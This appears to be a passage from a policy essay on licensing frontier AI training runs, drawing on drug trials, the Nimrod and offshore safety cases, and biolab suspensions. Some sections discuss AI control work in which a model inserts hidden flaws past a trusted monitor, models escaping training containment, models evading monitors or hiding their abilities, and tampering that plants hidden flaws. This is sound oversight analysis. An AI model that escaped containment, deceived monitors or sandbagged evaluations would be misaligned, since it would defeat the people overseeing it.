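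The delay needn't be expensive if the developer files its plan while it is still using its chips for an earlier run. There are also far fewer frontier training runs than drug trials, so a small expert office could read every plan. The office would need capable staff, because under a 30-day default the run can go ahead unless they object in time.

A drug company has to persuade not only the FDA but also an ethics board, which must approve the trial, and doctors, who must agree to give the drug. The Reagan-Udall Foundation reports that some trial sites won't start without written confirmation from the FDA, even though the law lets them start if the FDA hasn't responded within 30 days. An AI company that owns its data center has no such outside parties to persuade. If it rents computing power, the cloud provider could also refuse to start without written confirmation from the regulator, but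 it would be turning away a very large customer.

A hold on a training run would also run into the unit problem. A trial follows a written protocol, while developers change their data and methods during a run as they see what works. If every change needed a new 30-day wait, no run would finish, and if none did, the plan would soon no longer match the run. Borrowing from the device rules could help. A developer's plan could list the changes it may make freely, such as more reinforcement learning on the same kinds of programming tasks up to a set amount of compute. Other changes, such as giving the model internet access or adding virology tasks, would need a new filing. Unlike a device maker's plan, this one would have to cover the training itself, with limits that apply before the weights change.

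Some tests will always be unfinished when a run is ready to start, and the developer will offer to complete them later. The regulator can sometimes accept this without repeating the FDA's problems with confirmatory trials, because a frontier developer will soon want permission for more training. The regulator could let the current run begin but refuse to clear the next stage of reinforcement learning, or the next large run, until the developer delivers the results. A late test would then delay the developer's own plans, just as a late trial delays a drug company seeking approval. This wouldn't work for a developer's last model, or for one so valuable that the developer didn't mind waiting for its successor.

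## Showing that training is safe before it starts

A regulator that can hold up a training run still has to judge what the developer tells it, and a developer can follow every rule while telling the regulator little of use. The UK's Ministry of Defence had this problem with the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The ministry's rules required the Nimrod to have a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the plane was safe enough for its intended use. The safety case had been finished 18 months before the accident, and the project team responsible for the Nimrod had rated the hazard that destroyed the plane "Tolerable."

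### The Nimrod safety case

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refueling and touched a very hot air duct. The flaw dated from about 1969, and modifications in 1979 and 1989 added to it.

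BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. It left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified," including Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open.

The ministry's project team had put a fairly junior person in charge. The team signed off the work without reading BAE's reports carefully, then dealt with the remaining hazards, including H73, itself. QinetiQ, a defense technology company acting as independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the reports. In November 2004, before the case was complete, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call."

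The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave told nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The people who flew and maintained the planes did not help write the case, and very few knew it existed.

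The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It found that a competent safety case would have caught the hazard and prevented the loss. The fleet kept flying while BAE and the ministry worked on the case, so flights did not depend on finishing it. The ministry's requirement to demonstrate safety was therefore a documentary condition in practice.

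### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model won't break out of its training environment:

- **Claim (the objective).** The chance that the model gains control of any outside computer during this run is below 1 in 10,000.
- **Argument.** The training cluster has no connection to the internet, and if the model found another way out, a monitor would catch it in time.
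- **Evidence.** An outside team spent a month trying to get out and failed, and the monitor caught nearly all of the team's attempts.
- **Setting (the scope).** The case covers this cluster, these kinds of tasks and this amount of compute. If the developer gives the model internet access, it needs a new case.

The claim has to be about an outcome, because a developer could truthfully say "we followed industry best practice" about a dangerous run. The argument then has to explain why the evidence is enough to support the claim, which test results don't do on their own.

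The argument matters most when the claim is about very rare events. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective that the yearly chance of a system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below 1 in 10 million. No feasible number of tests could confirm that, so reviewers would have to rely on the argument, and they could easily miss a faulty step in it.

### Who has to prove what

In a safety case, the system is assumed to be unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued for the same starting point in *Affirmative safety* (2024), proposing that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that their activities keep risks below set limits.

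The burden of proof changes the result whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose the legal limit is a 5 percent chance of a serious incident during a run, and the best evidence puts the chance somewhere between 1 and 20 percent. If the regulator has to prove danger, it can't show that the risk is above 5 percent, so the run goes ahead. If the developer has to prove safety, it can't show that the risk is below 5 percent, so the run waits. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the NRC was in the position of having to prove danger.

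The affirmative duty also stops runs that are safe but whose developers can't prove it. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous abilities. For those systems, a strict duty would amount to a ban until the science improved. Some supporters would welcome that, but a legislature should understand this effect before adopting the duty.

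### Safety cases that changed oil platforms

The North Sea offers better evidence that safety cases can change machinery. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded and burned, killing 167 people. Regulations from 1992 required every offshore installation in British waters to have a safety case. After November 30, 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

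The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995, staff reading the safety cases had sent owners 13 notes about problems that would block acceptance and 575 about problems that might. In a limited sample of cases, about 10 percent of the notes led to tangible improvements in equipment or management, 45 percent led owners to clarify their argument, and 45 percent led them to send more information.

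Roughly nine in ten notes led only to more writing, but some of the physical changes were substantial. The owner of a floating platform replaced six mooring lines. The owner of a drilling rig agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The larger changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. The owner of another rig couldn't show that the risk to its crew was tolerable and wouldn't commit to upgrading it. That owner withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig for work in the UK.

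HSE also looked at 13 installations whose safety cases estimated risk before and after planned work. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of about 70 percent. This is limited evidence because the companies and their contractors made the estimates, much of the work was still to come, and three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE also acknowledged that the industry had other reasons to improve after Piper Alpha. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while most of the others gave more credit to the public inquiry into the disaster.

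Accident rates haven't settled the matter either. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* replied that published data, including data from the North Sea, didn't support her claim. A simple comparison between industries would prove little anyway, because governments tend to require safety cases for work that is already dangerous.

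HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the 1995 deadline, according to Baily (1996), an HSE official, in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Baily adds that HSE accepted many of them only after owners committed to major improvements. Owners didn't have time to finish all of that work before HSE accepted the cases, and by 1996 companies were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised. Drug companies similarly became slower to do the work they had promised once the FDA had approved their drugs.

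Even so, the owners took these cases more seriously than BAE and the ministry took the Nimrod's. They knew that HSE staff would read them, and that a platform without an accepted case would have to stop work. HSE thought this knowledge might have improved safety as much as its written objections did.

### How AI developers use safety cases

Buhl and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions to release a model, but noted that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but those on the Nimrod project would probably have said the same in 2005, the year before one of the aircraft crashed.

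Researchers have done some testing of the arguments AI developers might use. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs while trying to slip in hidden flaws, and used a weaker but trusted model and a little human labor to stop it. The best arrangements did much better than simple ones. Because one team tries to defeat the safeguards, this design gives stronger evidence than a list of safeguards, which shows only that they exist. But the attacker was GPT-4, and a newer model might find attacks that nobody thought of in 2023.

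Outside reviewers have also begun to check whole safety arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage. The independent evaluator METR reviewed the report and agreed with its overall conclusion but not all of its reasoning. Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so the review couldn't have affected its training.

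The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* moves closer to covering training itself. It requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight.

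In its September 2026 call for safety documentation, OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star." It doubted they could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of ability. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of model misbehavior.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. The emphasis is on containing the model during research, testing its alignment and monitoring its behavior during staff use, and preventing public misuse at release. These reviews could hold back a finished model, but they do less to limit how capable a model becomes during research, when most of the training takes place.

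### Before training, there is no model to test

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had trouble reviewing platforms before companies built them. The 1992 regulations also required a design safety case for each new fixed platform, and HSE had received 13 by March 1995. Some arrived too late to have much effect on the project. HSE attributed this partly to the newness of the rules and partly to a conflict between detail and timing. Details emerge as a project develops, so a detailed case almost always arrives late.

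This conflict is worse for training than for steel platforms, whose behavior engineers can calculate from drawings. After OpenAI first suspected that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it needed more than three weeks of further evaluations to confirm this, even though the model already existed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the result on September 1, 2026. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer asking for permission to start a run would have to address such abilities before there was a model to evaluate.

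**Forecasts from smaller models.** A developer can train several small models, measure what they can do and extend the trend. In an invented example, models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP solve 1, 3 and 9 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 3.1. A 9 percent success rate means odds of 0.09 ÷ 0.91, or about 0.10. Multiplying by 3.1 gives 0.31, so a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should solve about 0.31 ÷ 1.31, or 24 percent, of the tasks.

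*What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before training a model, developers tell governments its expected ability and the planned compute, data and dates. Scaling laws link ability to compute and data, so officials can check whether the figures are consistent. If a company planned to use ten times as much compute as before but expected no new abilities, officials could ask why.

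Belfield also warns that perfect prediction isn't possible and that developers should watch for surprises during the run. A line through three points is weak evidence for a decision about a much larger model. Reinforcement learning makes the forecast even less reliable, because a few weeks of training on hacking tasks could raise the score in a way that developers couldn't predict from small pretrained models. A forecast of a model's capabilities also doesn't predict what the model will try to do.

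**Arguments from containment.** A developer can instead argue that the model won't be able to cause harm during training, however capable it is. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, 2026). If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

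Containment has the advantage that the developer can test most of it before the run. The developer can have its previous model or a team of human hackers attack the environment, then fix the weaknesses they find. But the new model may be better at hacking than either, and containment is meant for that case. At 100 words a second, one copy of a model could write 3,500 words in 35 seconds, and a training run uses many copies at once. Because the copies could do so much before even a quick halt, halting is useful mainly as a backup to a network that is actually cut off.

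Developers also can't rely on containment to argue for safety once staff begin using the model for real work. A developer that relied on containment alone could safely finish training an extremely dangerous model and then have to decide what to do with it.

A regulator can grant permission in stages, letting the run begin on a forecast and a containment argument, then requiring the developer to stop at set checkpoints and show that both still hold. The evidence improves as the stakes rise, because by the later checkpoints there is a model to test. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, describes a plan of this kind from OpenAI. At each of a series of thresholds, every developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to test how well people can monitor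 the model, but it did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

It suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one sign that a model has reached a threshold. A developer can measure perplexity at any checkpoint with little compute, which makes it a good warning sign. But it would be a poor test of safety, since a model can get better at predicting ordinary text without becoming easier to control.

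### Proposals for approving runs in advance

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how a government might introduce approval for training runs in stages. Companies would first notify it of planned frontier runs. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, possibly as a structured case that the run was acceptably safe. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they do some rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. If they couldn't be assured that the risks were low enough, the run shouldn't happen.

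Belfield expects the risk assessment to add little burden because companies already assess risks when they plan a run. That is probably right, so the assessment alone would seldom change a run. Requiring preapproval could, since a company might have to revise its plan to get it. Belfield also proposes making access to large numbers of advanced chips depend on compliance, which would make it more likely that someone stops an unlawful run.

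ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* to require a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risks, including how they would shut down a system that posed unacceptable risk. A board of experts could order dangerous models to be shut down.

As described, the license mainly requires plans, which a developer could write without changing anything. The proposal's outright bans would have more effect. One would forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which alone would force developers to change how they work, since they already use models in their research. Another is apparently meant to forbid developing a system without a robust safety case, but the text says "unless a robust safety case cannot be made," which must be a mistake.

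Mark and Scher (2025) say in *Governing AI R&D* that such a regime would probably need a new act of Congress in the United States. They think courts would uphold a carefully written approval system but worry that agency procedure is too slow for AI. They also recommend that the rules define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when that entitlement begins. In a staged system, the license should state that passing one checkpoint gives no right to pass the next. Otherwise a developer could argue in court that the regulator had already approved the whole run.

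### A run with three checkpoints

Suppose the developer in the forecasting example wants to pretrain its model with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and then spend 60 days on reinforcement learning. The regulator lets it start because the forecast is 24 percent and a team of hackers failed to break out of the training environment. The license sets these conditions:

| Checkpoint | What the developer must show | What stops the run |
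|---|---|---|
| 1. A quarter of the way through pretraining | The model's score on secret hacking tasks is close to the forecast for this point, 13 percent | A score above 20 percent, or an unexplained score below 7 percent |
| 2. After pretraining, before the model gets any tools | A copy that outside testers have trained to hack solves no more than 35 percent; monitors catch at least 380 of 400 planted violations | A miss on either number, or an escape by the testers' copy from a duplicate of the training environment |
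| 3. Halfway through reinforcement learning | The same tests on the updated model, with a limit of 50 percent, and an explanation of every incident so far | A miss on either number, another escape, or an incident in which the model evaded a monitor and nobody can say how |

A very low score at checkpoint 1 counts as a warning because something may be wrong with the test. At checkpoint 3 the testers also have to consider that the model might be hiding its ability, so they again train a copy to do as well as it can.

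Now suppose the model scores 22 percent at checkpoint 1. It isn't dangerous yet, and that score would be within the limit at checkpoint 2. But its odds of success are 0.28 instead of the forecast 0.16, or about 1.8 times as high. If that ratio holds, the finished model's odds will be about 0.56 instead of 0.31, so it will solve 36 percent of the tasks and fail at checkpoint 2, even before the testers train a copy to hack.

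The run stops because the regulator allowed it based on a forecast that has turned out wrong. The developer might find that its data contained an unusual amount of hacking material, go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue without it. It could also settle for a smaller model, or apply for a higher limit with stronger safeguards. No risk assessment filed at the start would have forced the developer to make any of these changes to the run.

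If testing takes eight days and an idle cluster costs $5 million a day, each stop to wait for results costs $40 million. The sample safety case in Buhl and colleagues allows further training, up to 10 percent of the pretraining compute, before the developer needs a new case. With a similar margin, pretraining could continue for nine days after checkpoint 1 during testing, and the chips would sit idle only if the model failed the tests or the results took longer than nine days. Checkpoint 2 shouldn't have this margin, because the next step is to give the model tools.

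The numbers in the table are the weakest part of the scheme. Nobody can show that a model solving 35 percent of the tasks is safe to train further and one solving 40 percent isn't. A regulator could at least set the first limits near the score of the developer's previous model, since the developer has some experience from training it. The regulator could then raise the limits as developers show that their safeguards work on stronger models.

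### Keeping the demonstration from becoming a document

The regulator needs to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. Haddon-Cave cites safety researcher Tim Kelly's list of traps, which includes the "apologetic" safety case. In that kind of case, a developer admits that something doesn't work as intended and then explains why that's fine. A developer whose model scored 36 percent against a limit of 35 percent would correctly point out that the limit was arbitrary. Any other limit would be too, so the developer should argue for a different one before the next run.

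The number of trials has to be fixed too. Suppose a monitor catches only 85 percent of violations and the license requires 95 percent. In a test with 20 trials, it will catch at least 19 about 18 percent of the time. A developer that can take the test three times and report the best result will pass about 44 percent of the time with this monitor. With 400 trials, the same monitor would almost never catch the required 380.

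A safety case also needs a reviewer with the power to reject it. OpenAI's internal safety group can only make recommendations, and the leaders who decide are the ones who would lose out from a delay. HSE could refuse a safety case, but its record of 225 acceptances and no refusals is hard to interpret. HSE may have been good at getting owners to fix problems first, or it may have been reluctant to close platforms that the country relied on. The withdrawn rig suggests that at least one owner believed HSE might refuse. For AI, the public could learn more from a count of the runs that developers changed or abandoned during review than from a count of refusals.

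A regulator's power to refuse has to last beyond the first approval. Under Britain's 2005 offshore rules, owners have to review their safety cases thoroughly every five years or when the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells them to. According to Mondaq's *New safety case regulations for the offshore oil and gas industry*, HSE can suspend a case if it orders a revision and finds the result unacceptable. Five years between reviews would be far too long for a training run, but an AI regulator could demand a new case whenever the developer changed the tasks, the tools or the containment.

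The engineers who run the training should write the safety argument, and outsiders should try to find flaws in it. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, because outside consultants often knew little about the equipment. A railway inspector had told an earlier inquiry that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective." Haddon-Cave also complained that auditors tended to check whether a company had followed the process, not whether the argument was any good, and an auditor who did the same here could approve the table above without examining the model.

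The outsiders, whether officials or licensed private verifiers, need time and access as well. In his paper on sharing information, Belfield proposes that developers say before training which outside groups will test the model, what support they will have and how many weeks they will get. A license could set a minimum for each. A developer in a hurry would prefer a short test, but a team's failure to break out of the training environment in three days is much weaker evidence that the environment is secure than a failure to do so in a month.

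## Security that must be in place before work begins

Laboratories that study Ebola or anthrax must satisfy outside inspectors before they start work, and they can lose permission to continue if their containment fails. In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped work on the most dangerous pathogens at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The institute took more than eight months to regain full permission. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to protect its model weights and computing systems to a set level before a training run could start or continue.

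### How a laboratory gets permission

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of pathogens and toxins ("select agents") that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. A laboratory must register before working with any of them. Its application lists the agents it wants, the people who will have access, the work they will do and where they will do it. According to the program's annual report for 2019, inspectors then visit to check this information, and the laboratory must fix any problems they find before it gets a certificate.

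The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access to select agents. 8,360 people at 247 registered organizations had approval at the end of 2019. That year the program barred 27 others, most of them for criminal convictions, and carried out 189 inspections. Registrations last three years, and inspectors review changes such as a new room or a new pathogen. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the program can suspend all or part of its registration, or revoke it.

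### The Fort Detrick suspension

The institute sterilized its wastewater in a 1953 steam plant before the water left the base. In May 2018, storms flooded the plant's basement. About a week later, an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of unsterilized wastewater onto the grass near an open storm drain, Young reports in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* In June, the program suspended the institute's registration, apparently only in part.

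The institute switched to a chemical system to treat its wastewater. In January 2019 its compliance officer sent regulators a signed attestation with test results and new safety plans, and they accepted it. But in March, according to CDC records, inspectors found that the institute had tested the system before turning it on but had no way to tell whether it was still working properly. Nobody was checking the strength of the stored bleach, the pump's flow rate or the final concentration of bleach in the mixing tanks. The inspectors rated the problem "Moderate."

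A later inspection found that staff had propped open a door while moving large amounts of biohazardous waste, and that some laboratories had cracked ceilings. Then the institute reported two breaches of containment, on July 1 and July 11. The next day the CDC ordered it to stop work in the affected laboratories until it had investigated the causes. The suspension of its whole registration began on July 18, according to Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab that's working on an Ebola vaccine* (2019).

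In November 2019 the CDC let some work resume, but Army leaders and the CDC had to approve each set of studies. After another site visit, the CDC restored the full registration on March 27, 2020 (U.S. Army, 2020). The Army also said that nobody had been at risk and that no infectious agents had been found outside the containment areas. The institute's research on the new coronavirus had continued throughout because that virus wasn't on the select agent list.

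The cost of the suspension is hard to estimate. The Pentagon withheld $104 million from the institute and another Army laboratory, citing both the shutdown and possible financial mismanagement, according to Roll Call's *Army lab fights coronavirus and its own demons* (2020). About 71 percent of the money was still on hold when the suspension ended, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020). The Daily Beast's *Army Says It's $1 Billion Short on Coronavirus Prep* quotes a letter in which a Pentagon official wrote that the laboratories had been "unable to perform much of the planned work."

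Permanent repairs have taken far longer than the suspension. In 2022 the institute was still using temporary treatment units, which limited its research, according to the U.S. Army Garrison Fort Detrick's *Steam Sterilization Plant Replacement Environmental Assessment* (2022). The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Repair by Replacement of the Steam Sterilization Plant System, Fort Detrick, Maryland* estimated that a permanent plant would cost $25 million to $100 million and take about two and a half years to build. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* lists a $23.4 million contract for a decontamination system, due for completion in March 2027, almost nine years after the flood.

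### Why the suspension was binding

By February 2019 the institute had the documents its regulator wanted. They didn't help in July, because containment had failed twice and rewriting a plan couldn't fix that. The institute couldn't wait out the suspension either, since it stayed in force until the CDC agreed to lift it. In the inequality p × F + q × L > C, the fine F hardly mattered, and q, the chance of a halt, had become 1.

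The inspectors could also see many of the problems directly. They watched video of a worker partly entering a room of infected monkeys without a respirator. In a test, they released smoke in a laboratory and saw it drift into the corridor while someone held the door open for five to ten seconds.

Records can matter in this system too. In a letter, the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) suspended another laboratory's registration for failures in training and recordkeeping after inventory discrepancies. But these records track physical material, so a discrepancy might mean that a vial is missing.

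Inspections work only if inspectors look in the right place. The CDC had inspected the steam plant every year without noticing its disrepair, even though the basement tanks leaked at the top, so workers had to keep them about half full. The program's director, who had earlier been responsible for compliance at the institute, said he hadn't known about the leaks while he worked there.

### What there is to protect in a training run

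*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts, focuses on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. Reproducing them takes data, skilled staff and huge amounts of compute, but a thief who copies them needs only the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run it. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

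The large size of model weights helps the defender. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection (1.25 gigabytes a second) in about 27 minutes. If the data center's hardware limited outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the same theft would take about 23 days, giving the developer much more time to notice it. Such a limit is easier to impose during training than after release, when the company has to serve millions of customers. But a training run keeps producing checkpoints, and each one is another copy to protect.

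Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can give away a valuable technique in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. It identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain such knowledge. A license could reasonably require a developer to prevent outsiders from copying the weights, but no developer could meet a requirement that its training methods never leak.

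The computing cluster needs protection against tampering, because an attacker who got into it could alter the training data or code and give the model a hidden flaw. RAND's 2024 report deals only with theft, so a license based on it would need separate rules against tampering. Belfield's proposal covers both theft and tampering. Developers would at first only have to tell the government about their protections, and would later have to meet stricter standards.

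### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers a developer could probably stop. The measures in this table are simplified examples, and each level also requires the measures listed above it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Strong passwords, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | Two-step logins, central monitoring of company devices |
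| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to weights, software that lets staff use a model without copying it |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | Strict limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for sensitive actions |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, specially designed hardware, closely guarded buildings |

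Defining the levels by the attackers they must stop makes sense because attackers improve. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly help hackers who have few resources of their own. Measures that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop one with a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, so a license that only listed specific measures could become outdated even while every developer complied with it.

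### How far developers have to go

Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. There is little newer public evidence. In a talk called *Security*, published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker said that developers don't publicly state their security levels and that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outgoing data. Those protections weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so they probably fell short of SL3. Developers may have improved considerably since then, but outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers say.

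*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists 43 security controls and aims for developers to reach SL5, the highest level, by 2028 or 2029. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. A license that required SL5 now would therefore stop frontier training for a year or more, even at a company that wanted to comply. Belfield expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies for SL4 and SL5, and Nevo has proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

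Cost estimates are harder to find than time estimates. A single wastewater plant at Fort Detrick may cost up to $100 million. An isolated data center with custom hardware would presumably cost more, though the developer would be spending billions on chips anyway.

### How the condition would change a run

Like the select agent certificate, a training license could name the approved buildings, people and work. The run could take place only in data centers that had met the required security level. A developer that wanted to spread a run across four sites would have to secure all four and the connections between them, so it might choose one site and a smaller run.

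Fewer employees would have access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require a person to have read access to all of its weights, so most researchers could use the model through a restricted interface. The engineers who maintain the cluster would still need more access. If the license required background checks, as the select agent program does, the developer would have to start them well before the run.

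Limits on network connections would affect the training itself. A model that learns to use websites could practice on saved pages instead of the live internet, but someone would have to prepare and update the copies. The limits would affect OpenAI, which already trains offline, less than a rival that still allows live access.

The largest effect could be on the start date. Suppose a developer plans to begin a run in 8 months, and its license requires SL4 (all numbers here are invented). Changes to the building will take 9 months, background checks 6, and new network hardware 14. The developer can do all three at once, so the work will take 14 months. An outside team will then attack the system for 2 months, and fixing and rechecking the weaknesses it finds will take another month. The run can start after 17 months, 9 months later than planned.

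If each month of delay costs $100 million, waiting costs $900 million. The developer could instead rent space in a data center that already meets SL4 and will have room in 11 months. That would cost $500 million, with $300 million from a 3-month delay and $200 million in extra rent, so the developer would probably move the run there. Or it might train a smaller model that didn't need SL4, which would cost even less if customers wanted it.

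If the license required only a plan for reaching SL4, the developer could write the plan in a month and start on time. The weights would then have only the old defenses for the whole run. Publishing a description of weight security, as California's SB 53 requires of large developers, wouldn't delay the run either.

Much of the delay comes from starting late. If the developer had begun the security work nine months earlier, it could have met the condition without postponing the run. A government that intends to require SL4 in two years should announce the requirement now and keep to the date. If it postponed the date, developers that had prepared would lose money compared with those that had assumed it would.

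### Passing an inspection and stopping a thief

A security certificate can remain valid after the protection it covers has failed. The retailer Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing some 40 million of its customers' card numbers. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a certificate as proof of security. One case doesn't show that certificates are useless, though, since uncertified companies may be easier to rob.

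Fort Detrick's chemical system was a similar case. It had passed its tests at the start. After the 2018 spill, Army officials had also pointed to tests showing that the laboratory drains contained enough disinfectant to kill any pathogens. Young found that the institute had run these tests when no one was working in the laboratories, and that it had checked the drains only that one time between January 2015 and at least March 2022.

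A license could instead require that the protection withstand an attempted theft. Before a run, the developer could place a dummy file the size of a checkpoint where the real ones will go, and an outside team would have eight weeks to copy it out of the data center. Some of the team would start with an ordinary employee's access, since SL3 and above are supposed to stop insiders. If the team got the file out, the run would wait until the developer had fixed the weakness and the team had tried again. The team should return without warning during the run, because engineers in a hurry may open a connection and forget to close it.

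Attack exercises can also be unreliable. In 2004 the US Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee had seen plans for a mock attack in advance. The regulator should therefore choose the team, keep its methods secret and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to, so that the team doesn't lose its next job because of a harsh result.

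A private team also can't imitate a major intelligence agency very well. If ten people fail to steal a file in eight weeks, that is decent evidence that the security would stop a criminal gang, but weak evidence that it would stop an agency with thousands of staff and years to prepare. For SL4 and SL5, government hackers would have to take part in the test, and the regulator would still have to inspect the design, buildings and hardware. Some of the judgment would rest on expert opinion, as it does in a safety case.

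### Objections to a security prerequisite

Strict security slows research. Engineers who need a colleague to approve each action, or who work without the internet, will get less done, and they may find ways around the rules. Thiergart and colleagues therefore call for standards that interfere with productivity as little as possible. A license could also exempt small experiments and apply the strictest rules only to large runs and dangerous models. Research would still be somewhat slower, and whether that is worth accepting depends on how much damage a stolen model could do.

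The condition could also give rich companies an advantage. If reaching SL4 costs $500 million, that is 5 percent of a year's budget for a developer that spends $10 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $1 billion. Smaller developers could reduce this disadvantage by renting space in shared secure data centers. The owner might be a large competitor, though, so the government may have to make sure its prices are fair.

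The select agent program provides only weak evidence of this effect. The number of registered organizations fell by 15 percent between 2015 and 2019, and 75 withdrew during those years. Those that left in 2019 said they no longer needed to work with the agents. The burden of the rules may have contributed to such decisions, but it's impossible to confirm this from the program's numbers.

It's possible that no company can reliably keep out a determined state, in which case requiring SL5 would amount to a ban on frontier training. SL3 or SL4 would still stop many thieves, so a regulator could require one of those first and raise the level once attack exercises showed that developers could meet a higher one.

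The condition wouldn't stop a developer from misusing its own model, and it wouldn't make sense for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. Even a secure laboratory has to trust some of its staff. The FBI's chief suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Fort Detrick institute. A training license would need other conditions on how the developer uses the model. Those conditions also depend on security, because a regulator that halts a run can't do much about a copy that someone has already stolen.

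## What has made developers pause training

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published policies setting out when they would stop training. No regulator halts a run if a developer breaks its policy, but these policies are the closest test so far of a license condition that suspends training when a model becomes too capable. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, and Anthropic announced in November that it had reached one of its own thresholds.

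### The promises and how they changed

People in the field call these promises if-then commitments. If a model gains a defined dangerous ability before the safeguards for it are ready, the developer promises to stop until they are. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended in 2023 that companies choose the thresholds and safeguards in advance, and be prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards weren't in place.

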